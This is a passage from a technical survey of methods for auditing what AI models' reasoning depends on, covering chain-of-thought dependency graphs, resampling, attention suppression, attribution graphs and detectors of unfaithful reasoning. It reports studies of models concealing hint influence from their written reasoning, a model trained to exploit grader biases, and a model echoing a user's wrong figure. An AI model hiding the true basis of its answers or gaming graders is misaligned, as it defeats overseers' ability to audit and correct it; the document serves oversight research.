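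A solution that is not closed can be better for an audit than one that is. If the release agent gives e and a as the parents of f, then c and d do not lead to f and the solution fails the closure test, even though the audit report is good independent support. One AIME solution in the paper fails the same way because it mixes two routes to the right answer.

A third method merges several solutions to the same problem. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample five solutions, remove steps with unusual wording, and have a language model turn each solution into a graph. Each arrow between two steps gets a weight between 0 and 1, based on the model's stated confidence and the words the steps share. The software averages each arrow's weight over the five graphs, counting a missing arrow as 0, and deletes arrows that average below 0.3. A language model then writes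 a new solution by following the merged graph.

This can improve an answer, but the merged graph is not a record of any one run. An arrow that occurs in only one of the five solutions has a weight of at most 0.2, so the software always deletes it. If four runs approved the release because of the audit and one because of the build evidence, the build route would disappear. If both routes were common enough to survive, f would have arrows from c, e and a, but the graph would not show which premises belong together.

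### Arrows with different meanings

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought, in which they also plan, express doubt, backtrack and check their work. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels these relations separately. It splits the text into sentences, or into clauses when one sentence does two jobs, as in "x should be 17, but I should double-check". Each unit gets one of eight labels, such as reasoning, planning or assumption, and each arrow between units gets one of 14 relation labels.

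Only some of these arrows belong in a justification graph. Arrows labeled "infer" link a premise to a result. Others link a plan to the step that carries it out, or a claim to a remark doubting it. If an overseer withdrew a claim and everything reachable from it by any arrow, they would also withdraw the plan to check that claim.

The label "support" helps an overseer find alternative justifications, because it links a claim to a later step that reaches the same claim independently. If the release agent first infers f from the audit report and later infers it again from the build evidence, the overseer can merge the two statements of f into one claim with two justifications. But annotators also use the label when a conclusion merely agrees with a statement in the question, so the overseer has to check that the later derivation has premises of its own. The graph will still lack any justification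 that the agent never wrote down.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ling and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A step with one conclusion | A step from one of five solutions | A sentence or clause |
| Arrow | Parent to conclusion, with the reasoning written out | Logical relation with a weight | One of 14 labelled relations |
| Who draws the arrows | Usually the model that solves the problem | A language model | People, then a language model |
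| Check on the graph | Human reviewers accepted 49 of 50 samples | Agreement between the five solutions | Agreement between human annotators, and between models and humans |

Lee and colleagues measured agreement between annotators most carefully. Two people independently annotated each of 31 solutions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.885 for the units' labels and 0.919 for the arrows. Outsiders might agree less, because all four annotators had helped design the scheme and they worked from the same division into units.

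Language models did worse. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.646 against the human arrows on F1, which combines the share of a model's arrows that were right with the share of the right arrows it found. GPT-5-mini scored 0.425. When a person corrected the model's graphs instead of drawing new ones, the score was 0.869, but an annotator who starts from a finished graph will tend to leave doubtful arrows alone. Annotating 1,260 solutions this way cost about $2,600.

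Three recent models agreed much better with one another, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95, when Liu and colleagues gave them the same prompt and solutions. Their task was easier because the solutions had roughly three to ten steps, each with a marked result, and the arrows had no labels, whereas the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 units per AIME problem in the study by Lee and colleagues. Models can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

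Both large collections of graphs are sparse. Steps average about 1.3 incoming arrows in the mathematical solutions that Zhang and colleagues collected, and between 1.3 and 2.0 in the data from Lee and colleagues. As problems get harder, the number of conclusions that follow from the most-used step grows faster than the number of premises that any step needs. Removing a single step would therefore usually have little effect, except for the few steps that many conclusions depend on.

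An extracted graph can keep an overseer from withdrawing conclusions that don't depend on an error. Lee and colleagues had a model look for errors in the reasoning models' solutions. Of the steps it judged wrong, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, often because the solver had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% had a path to a right answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. The researchers checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand and found that 3 were unconnected because the graph was missing an arrow.

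The paths that do reach the answer are less certain. In DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions, about 89% of errors had no path to the answer, whether Gemini models or GPT-5.1 drew the graph. But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer was 7.0% with the Gemini models and 1.1% with GPT-5.1.

Even a perfect annotator can't detect an influence that the agent leaves out of its text, such as the manager's reassuring message.

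### Changing a sentence and measuring the effect

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies the influence of single sentences in three ways to find out what a model relied on. The main analysis covers one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It uses one right and one wrong solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 solutions average 144 sentences.

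Earlier researchers stopped a model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This test makes calculations look most important, because the forced answer changes when a result appears. But if the model always reaches a necessary calculation late, forced answers before that point will be wrong, so the test can't show how much the earlier sentences contributed.

*Resampling* avoids the problem by letting the model finish. To test sentence Sᵢ, the experimenter cuts the text just before it and has the model write 100 new continuations, each starting with some replacement sentence Tᵢ. Another 100 continuations keep Sᵢ. The importance of Sᵢ is the difference between the final answers in the two groups:

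importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(answer | Tᵢ, with Tᵢ unlike Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is 0 for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. The condition on Tᵢ excludes replacements that only reword the original. To apply it, the software turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists.

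Suppose Sᵢ is "the audit report is genuine". If the agent approves the release in 90% of continuations with this sentence and in 50% with a different one, the importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If it approves in 90% of each group, the importance is 0.

The same continuations show how one sentence affects a later one, F:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ) − P(F appears | Tᵢ, with Tᵢ unlike Sᵢ).

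A sentence counts as an appearance of F if it is close enough to F in meaning. A positive value means that Sᵢ makes F more likely. The values for all pairs form a graph with weighted arrows.

Sentences containing plans or doubts had more influence on the answer than those containing recalled facts or calculations. In the release example, "let me check the audit report first" might influence the whole solution, but it is not a reason to think the release is safe. An arrow in this graph can therefore start from a sentence that could not be a premise.

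Resampling also tests a single sentence, and the agent can make the same claim in another. The audit report remains in the agent's context, so an agent that leaves out "the report is genuine" may still write it three sentences later. Low importance can therefore mean that the claim didn't matter or that the agent would have made it later anyway.

*Receiver heads* are parts of the network whose attention narrows to a few sentences. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between tokens to get a weight W(i, j) from each sentence i to each earlier sentence j. They then scored every sentence by the attention it receives from later text:

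score(j) = average of W(i, j) over sentences i at least four places after j.

Most heads spread their attention, but some have a few very high scores. Kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution, identifies these heads. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis mostly favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Disabling such heads lowered the model's accuracy more than disabling random ones.

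This method gives each sentence a single score and doesn't show which later sentences depend on it. The scores also correlated only weakly with a sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling (average rank correlation 0.22).

*Attention suppression* tests pairs of sentences directly. The experimenter keeps the text fixed, blocks all attention to sentence i in every layer and head, and recalculates the probabilities of every later token. If Dₜ is the KL divergence between the probabilities for token t with and without the block, then

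effect(i → j) = average of log Dₜ over the tokens t in sentence j.

Blocking out a sentence while keeping the text fixed is meant to isolate that sentence's direct effect on another. Blocking "the signing key is valid" may hardly affect f if the model can still read "the binary matches the source". The method takes much less computation than resampling because it needs one recalculation per sentence instead of 100 new continuations. But it assumes that the network still works normally with a sentence blocked out, which is not certain.

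Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared suppression with resampling, which doesn't need that assumption. The two sets of arrows were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. For sentences fewer than five places apart, it was 0.34. The researchers consider this agreement substantial, given that resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects. But it is still far too low for an overseer to accept a particular arrow from one method without testing it with the other.

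### Why deleting one premise at a time is not enough

Resampling and suppression both change one sentence at a time, so they can miss a premise when another route leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the release agent approves exactly when f has logical support. With both routes intact, deleting any one of the four assumptions leaves f supported and the agent still approves, so a graph built from these tests would have no arrows into f.

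Measuring probabilities instead of decisions helps a little. If removing the report lowers the chance of approval from 99% to 90%, the KL divergence is above zero. But when either route alone makes the agent almost certain, removing one of them leaves the divergence close to zero.

The remedy is to remove claims in groups. An experimenter can start with all four claims and delete them one by one, restoring a claim only if the agent no longer approves without it. The remaining claims form a minimal supporting set. The experimenter then excludes one member of that set and repeats the process on the other three claims to look for another set.

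| Claims left | Decision | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d | Approve | Leave a out |
| c, d | Approve | Leave b out |
| d | Refuse | Put c back |
| c | Approve | Leave d out: {c} is a supporting set |
| a, b, d | Approve | Start again without c |
| b, d | Refuse | Put a back |
| a, d | Refuse | Put b back |
| a, b | Approve | Leave d out: {a, b} is a supporting set |

These eight tests find both routes. If extra evidence never turns an approval into a refusal, there are no others, because any other minimal set would have to leave out c and either a or b. It would then lie within {b, d} or {a, d}, and the agent refuses on both. An overseer can run the same search over the stored justifications of an assumption-based truth maintenance system. Here, each step of the search requires running the model instead of consulting a stored record.

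Finding one supporting set takes about as many tests as there are claims, and each test needs many runs because the model's output is partly random. For a real solution with 144 sentences and 100 continuations per test, that is 14,400 continuations for a single set. Testing every pair of sentences would take more than a million, and would still miss the dependence if there were three separate routes to the conclusion. The number of supporting sets can also be exponential, as in the example of 20 platforms and two laboratories. The search may miss some sets because models sometimes drop a conclusion when they get more evidence.

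An extracted graph can reduce the number of conditions to test by suggesting which claims to remove together. If it shows c and d on one route and a, b and e on another, the experimenter can test with nothing removed, with each route removed in turn, and with both removed. These four conditions are enough to show that either route suffices. They would miss a supporting set that draws on both routes, such as {a, d}, if the agent accepted one.

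Removing a claim also means removing its copies and consequences. If the experimenter deletes b but leaves e in the text, the agent can still read that the binary matches the source. The experimenter also has to remove the original document, or the agent may derive the claim again. The restatement and inference labels in Lee and colleagues' graphs would help find the copies and consequences.

### How well the two kinds of graph match

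Lee and colleagues tested whether suppression scores could predict the arrows that annotators draw. They calculated the scores for solutions by QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B to AIME problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, then compared the highest-scoring pairs with the annotated graphs. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

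Annotation mistakes explain only part of the mismatch. The researchers examined 30 pairs of steps with extremely high suppression scores but no arrow in the annotated graph. The annotation was wrong in 23% of them. In the rest, the steps were unconnected or linked only through other steps.

Nearby sentences often share notation and phrasing, so blocking one can change the wording of the next without changing its content. A premise the model has restated nearby may have a low score even though the conclusion needs it. The result is therefore evidence against using suppression scores to find premises, but it doesn't show that the models ignored their written premises. Lee and colleagues mention work that recovers inference arrows from a network's internal states on artificial logic problems. Researchers have also built graphs from a network's internal features.

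### Measuring dependence outside the graph

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take an extracted graph as given and measure how much of the model's dependence on its earlier steps it explains. For every token in a step, they calculate the next-token probabilities in three contexts. One contains the question q and all earlier steps, one contains q and only the step's parents in the graph, and one contains q alone. Each also includes the part of the current step already written. The differences give two quantities:

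D₁ = Σ D[ p(token | q, all earlier steps) ‖ p(token | q, parents) ]

D₂ = Σ D[ p(token | q, parents) ‖ p(token | q) ]

D₂ measures what the parents contribute, and D₁ measures what the other earlier steps add. The unfaithfulness score, D₁/(D₁ + D₂), is the share that comes from those other steps, for one step or for a whole response.

Suppose the extracted graph gives c as the only parent of f, and the agent approves with probability 0.9 given all its reasoning, 0.6 given only c, and 0.5 given no earlier steps. If the decision is a single token, D₁ is 0.226 and D₂ is 0.020, so the graph omits 92% of the measured dependence.

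The split comes from the chain rule for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Averaged over everything the model might write,

I(step; all earlier steps | q) = I(step; parents | q) + I(step; other earlier steps | q, parents).

The last two terms are the averages of D₂ and D₁. Liu and colleagues approximate the probabilities by giving the model a text with steps cut out. The model might respond oddly to such a text, and any odd response would also count as dependence.

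A separate calculation splits the same total between steps on a path to the answer, called answer-reaching, and the rest, called off-path. The inefficiency score is the off-path steps' share of dependence.

### Testing the score with hidden hints

To test whether the unfaithfulness score detects undisclosed influence, Liu and colleagues added private information to the prompt and told the model not to mention it. In one version, an expert endorsed the model's previous answer. In another, the model received an outline taken from its earlier solution. The researchers expected the endorsed answer to affect the final answer most and the outline to affect the whole response. The table shows Qwen3-30B's average scores without and with each hint, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of questions that combine facts from several documents.

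| Hint | Part scored | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed answer | Final answer | 3.1% → 5.0% | 2.9% → 6.2% | 5.5% → 7.7% |
| Endorsed answer | Whole response | 17.7% → 17.2% | 19.7% → 19.6% | 26.0% → 24.2% |
| Outline | Final answer | 3.1% → 3.4% | 2.9% → 4.0% | 5.5% → 6.1% |
| Outline | Whole response | 17.7% → 18.9% | 19.7% → 20.5% | 26.0% → 32.8% |

The endorsed answer has a consistent effect, but the outline has a clear effect only on the document questions. On MATH, the outline's effect almost vanished when GPT-6.1 Terra drew the graphs instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the score moving from 19.7% to 19.8%.

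In a third version, the expert called the earlier answer wrong, and the researchers kept only the cases where the model changed its answer. With Ministral-3-8B on the document questions, the score for the final answer rose from 14.8% to 32.6%, and the score for the whole response from 22.1% to 32.1%. With Qwen3-30B on MATH, both changes were smaller than the margin of error.

One example shows why a reader could not do this job. The problem asks for the area inside the curve x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. With or without a hint, Qwen3-30B rearranged the equation, completed the square, found a radius of 5 and gave the area as 25π. The extracted graph was the same four-step chain every time, but the score for the whole response was 4.7% without a hint, 17.2% with the endorsed answer and 21.5% with the outline.

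The score detects such hints only indirectly, because the three contexts have different earlier steps but the same prompt. A model that already has the answer from a hint gains less from the parent steps, so D₂ falls and the share outside the graph can rise. If the manager's message alone determines the release agent's decision, both D₁ and D₂ are zero and the score is undefined.

Alternative support is a problem here too, because each step has only one set of parents. Suppose the annotator picks c as the parent of f. If the agent draws on both routes and each adds to its confidence, the contribution of e and a counts as unfaithful, even though they are good premises. If either route alone is enough, adding e and a to c changes nothing, so D₁ is zero even if the agent relied on the build evidence.

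### Uncertainty, correctness and training

The model tended to be less sure of answers that depended more on things outside the graph. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation between the final answer's unfaithfulness score and its uncertainty ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Some correlation is expected because both measures come from the same next-token probabilities, and because removing steps can do little to change an answer that the model would give anyway. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. An overseer therefore can't infer from a low score that the answer is correct, or from a correct answer that the model followed its written reasoning.

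Liu and colleagues also tried to train models to depend more on the parents in the graph. They started from a standard method in which a model answers training problems and then trains on its own correct solutions. Their version maximizes

(1 − α) log p(solution | full history) + α log p(solution | parents only),

where α is between 0.0005 and 0.005. The added term rewards the model for being able to predict each step from its parents. Another version deletes off-path steps from the solutions before training, and a joint version does both. Methods that restrict attention go further and prevent a step from reading anything outside its declared premises.

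The added term alone had almost no measurable effect. In five comparisons covering three models, it lowered average unfaithfulness by 0.03 to 0.45 percentage points relative to standard training, always less than one standard error. Joint training did better. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% with standard training but only to 18.3% with joint training. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.8%.

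Deleting off-path steps had a clearer effect. It reduced Qwen3-4B's inefficiency on MATH to 10.0%, compared with 16.8% after standard training, without lowering accuracy. But off-path steps can include a second route to the answer. If the graph lists c as the only parent of f, the steps about the key and the build log are off-path, and deleting them would produce training data in which the agent approves the release on the audit report alone. A model trained this way could learn to leave out the evidence an overseer would need if the report later turned out to be forged.

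## Tracing dependencies inside the network

Changing the text of a chain of thought shows which sentences influence a model, but not the computation inside the network that connects them. An attribution graph approximately maps how input tokens and internal features contributed to one output token. Because it doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning, it could show that the manager's reassuring message contributed to the release agent's approval even if that reasoning never mentions the message.

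Researchers at Anthropic developed the best-known version. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

Besides its attention layers, which move information between token positions, a language model has MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position, and add their results to it. The units of an MLP layer are called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues get a more readable graph in five steps:

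1. **Train transcoders.** A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at any time. Training penalizes both errors in the imitation and the amount of activity. Many features end up responding to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Texas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
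2. **Build a replacement model for one prompt.** The software puts the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. It copies the attention weights and scaling factors from the original model's run and holds them fixed. It also adds an error term wherever the imitation is inexact, so the replacement gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. **Calculate the edges.** An edge is the source feature's activation times its effective weight on the target.
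4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct and indirect influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. **Check by intervention.** Researchers change selected features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

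In symbols, the edge from source s to target t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w adds up all the direct routes from s to t. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. This simple addition is possible only because step 2 fixes the attention weights and scaling factors.

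Step 5 is necessary because a transcoder can reproduce the original network's outputs through a different computation, so the graph is a hypothesis about the model until someone has tested it.

### Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

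The researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand. The resulting graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "say Austin", which also receives input from "say a capital". They then changed these groups in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
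| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The model therefore does take the intermediate step, although no annotator could have extracted it from the text because the model never wrote it down. The graph also contains direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the memorized link exists alongside the two-step route.

Another example is closer to the release agent and the manager's message. A user asked the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 in the next step of the problem, with no sign of the model calculating the cosine. Suppressing the features for either number moved the model away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues chose this prompt already suspecting what they would find, which an overseer usually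 can't do. The graph also didn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

### Errors, fixed attention and cost

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The lowest error for an 18-layer research model was 11.5%. These errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the 18-layer model without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones, where the original was more than 80% confident.

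The error terms close this gap, but no edges lead into them, so the graph does not show what produced them. In one test, a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

Interventions only partly support the graphs. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, but their responses differed considerably more in later layers.

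Holding attention fixed causes a different kind of gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. A graph for the release agent might likewise trace the word "safe" to the audit report without showing why the agent consulted the report instead of the build log.

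The graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are off. Doyle's truth maintenance system would record this dependence in an OUT-list. A researcher using an attribution graph has to guess which of millions of inactive features to add.

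Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of the successes.

Reading the graphs also takes time. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) say that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 600 to 5,000 features. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one. Each graph covers one output token, so reading a graph for every token in a 1,000-token chain of thought would take about 2,000 hours.

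### Progress since the original method

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which is a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. Listing the pairs that contribute most to the score shows what the head was matching.

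In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant attention heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the attention scores made the model predict common aunt names instead of "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes partly obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

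This extension uses features that reconstruct the residual stream, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also explains each position's score separately, although attention depends on how the scores compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) instead addresses the problem by splitting the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable components.

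Other work in 2026 has made the graphs easier to produce and read. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs. Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules instead of by hand. Their software tests each feature on several prompts related to the original and groups features that respond to the same concept. For the Dallas prompt, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

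To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another. This produced the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between US states, compared with 0.7% for randomly chosen features. The success rate was 77.8% for authors of books, 41.7% for founders of companies and 18.9% for the first names of painters. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention when the default failed. The rates therefore show how often some intervention worked, not how reliably the effect of a given intervention could be predicted in advance.

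The underlying approximation is still disputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, notes that published comparisons disagree on how transcoders rank against a related method. Georg Lange and colleagues argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had already found a possible example in a prompt about Copenhagen. Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version reduced this interaction to features in the first layer.

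### Why a sum of contributions is not a justification

In the release example, e ("the binary matches the source") needs both the signing key and the build log, while f ("this release is safe to publish") needs either the build evidence or the audit report. An attribution graph shows both cases the same way, as arrows whose weights add up.

Suppose a "safe to publish" feature receives 3 from features about the build and 3 from features about the audit. With a threshold of 2, either contribution is enough to activate it, but with a threshold of 5, it needs both. The arrows and their weights are the same in both cases, but losing the audit report would turn the feature off only if the threshold is 5.

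An overseer could look up the threshold and, for a single feature with fixed inputs, use it with the contributions to work out which combinations are enough to activate the feature. But those combinations may not be enough for the rest of the network. With a threshold of 2, losing one route leaves the feature active but halves its activation from 6 to 3, which may be too little for the next feature. Removing an input can also redirect attention or switch on inactive features, and the graph doesn't represent either change.

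Kamath and colleagues probably saw such a change. They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all attention heads to alter the answer about Aunt Sally. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts doing so. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect. A backup head like this provides alternative support only once the main route fails, so a graph of the original run can omit it.

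The size of a feature's contribution also poorly predicts whether changing that feature would change the answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the 49 other states. They succeeded for 40 states using their own groups of features and for 38 using groups drawn by people. When they instead chose the features with the most influence in the graph, they succeeded for at most six states, even with about 100 features per attempt and more total influence than the groups had.

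Conversely, suppressing features that contribute little support can change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader, including higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". Most of the support came from general recipe features and only a little from features representing the grader's biases, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

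Even this result doesn't prove that the answer needed the bias features, because the researchers pushed them to negative values, which works against the answer instead of only removing support for it. To identify AND and OR dependencies, an experimenter has to remove contributions individually and in combination, as with sentences in a chain of thought, and let the attention patterns change each time.

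### Detecting errors from the shape of the graph

An attribution graph may be useful even if nobody reads it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which trains a classifier to recognize reasoning errors from statistics about the graph.

"Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph" trains a transcoder for every MLP layer of the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and builds one graph for each reasoning step, at the step's last token. It prunes each graph and computes three kinds of statistics: overall measures such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the output, the activity and influence of the features, and the connections between them. A standard classifier then uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

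The test problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table shows AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its internal activations.

| Test problems | Steps that are wrong | Best baseline | CRV | CRV trained on one other set |
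|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 (arithmetic), 45.77 (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 69.59 (Boolean), 55.11 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 57.04 (arithmetic), 44.37 (Boolean) |

CRV beats every baseline when it is trained and tested on the same kind of problem, but it transfers badly to other kinds, and two of the transfer scores are worse than guessing. Training on all three sets together restores most of the performance, with scores of 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, so the classifier needs training examples of the errors it has to detect.

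Because errors are rare, even the arithmetic score produces many false alarms. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the errors also flags 37% of the correct steps, about 366. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the errors means flagging almost 80% of the correct steps. The GSM8K labels are also less certain because they come from a larger language model, while a program confirmed every label kept in the other two sets.

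Zhao and colleagues traced two arithmetic errors to particular features and corrected them. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. A multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, amplifying a multiplication feature made the model treat a leading minus sign correctly. These cases show that a feature flagged by the method can cause an error, but they don't show how often such repairs would work.

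CRV predicts whether a step is correct, whereas a justification graph shows what the step rests on. If the release agent ignored the build log but correctly stated that the binary matches the source, CRV would not be expected to flag the statement. Statistics describing the pattern of connections were also the least important to CRV's predictions. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing the measures of activity and influence lowered it to 88.31. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too computationally demanding for routine checking.

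### Comparing internal and written reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question closer to an audit, which is whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper's system, CIE-Scorer, builds one graph from the model's internal features and another from the written sentences, then measures how much the two differ.

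The software saves computation by tracing only some tokens, giving priority to those that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows. It builds a small attribution graph for each sentence from these tokens. A neural network compresses that graph into a list of numbers, which becomes the sentence's node in the internal graph. For the written graph, the software averages the model's activations over the sentence's tokens.

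The edges in both graphs follow the same rule. For sentence i and a later sentence j,

A(i, j) = [j = i + 1] + λ · max(0, cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

The bracket is 1 if j comes directly after i and 0 otherwise. The cosine measures the similarity between the two sentences' vectors, and λ sets the weight given to that similarity. The software rescales the edges, finds the best match between the two graphs and adds up the remaining differences in nodes and edges. If the total exceeds a threshold, the software labels the reasoning unfaithful.

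These edges measure order and similarity, not dependence. If the release agent writes its six claims in the order a to f, each claim gets an edge to the next, but only the edge from e to f leads from a premise to its conclusion. The claims "the audit report is genuine" and "the auditor re-ran the tests" may get a strong edge because they are about the same audit, although neither supports the other. The attribution graphs do estimate causal contributions, but only within each sentence's graph, and the compression discards the individual arrows.

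CIE-Scorer was right in 69% to 78% of cases on four sets of questions covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. On the logic questions it scored 69.0%, against 52.9% for a language model acting as judge. Most of the signal seems to lie in the numbers describing each sentence, because removing the similarity edges lowered accuracy only from 69.0% to 65.0% on logic and from 78.0% to 74.0% on misconceptions. Without those edges, only the links between neighbouring sentences remain, and these are identical in the internal and written graphs.

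People labeled each chain of thought faithful or unfaithful based on observable signs, such as an argument that merely rationalizes an answer. CIE-Scorer learns from these labels to make the distance small for reasoning marked faithful and large for the rest. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with annotators who could not see the model's internal process.

Selecting tokens makes longer texts more manageable. CIE-Scorer traced roughly a third as many tokens as CRV and used about half as much memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four question sets when run on a processor with 80 gigabytes.

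### Premises held in the weights

The Dallas prompt doesn't mention Texas. To reach "Austin", the model also used the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A justification graph would list both facts as premises, but neither is a node in the attribution graph. The learned knowledge is instead part of the weight on the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", so an overseer can suppress the idea of Texas but has no separate premise to withdraw.

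A graph that covers only the context omits premises the model learned in training. Suppose the release agent accepts the audit report because it learned during training that the auditing firm is reliable. No document in its context says so, so deleting documents, singly or in combination, will never reveal the premise. If the firm later turns out to have invented its audits, the overseer needs to find every conclusion that relied on the firm's reputation. Telling the agent about the fraud and asking again would not reliably show whether it had relied on that reputation, because the news could change its decision even if it had never held a view of the firm.

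*Circuit-Diff* uses factual edits to locate a piece of knowledge in an attribution graph. Editing a fact in the weights can also change the agent's answers, but neither method shows which source the model learned the fact from. Training-data attribution tries to identify the source by estimating how an output would change if a document had been missing from the training data.

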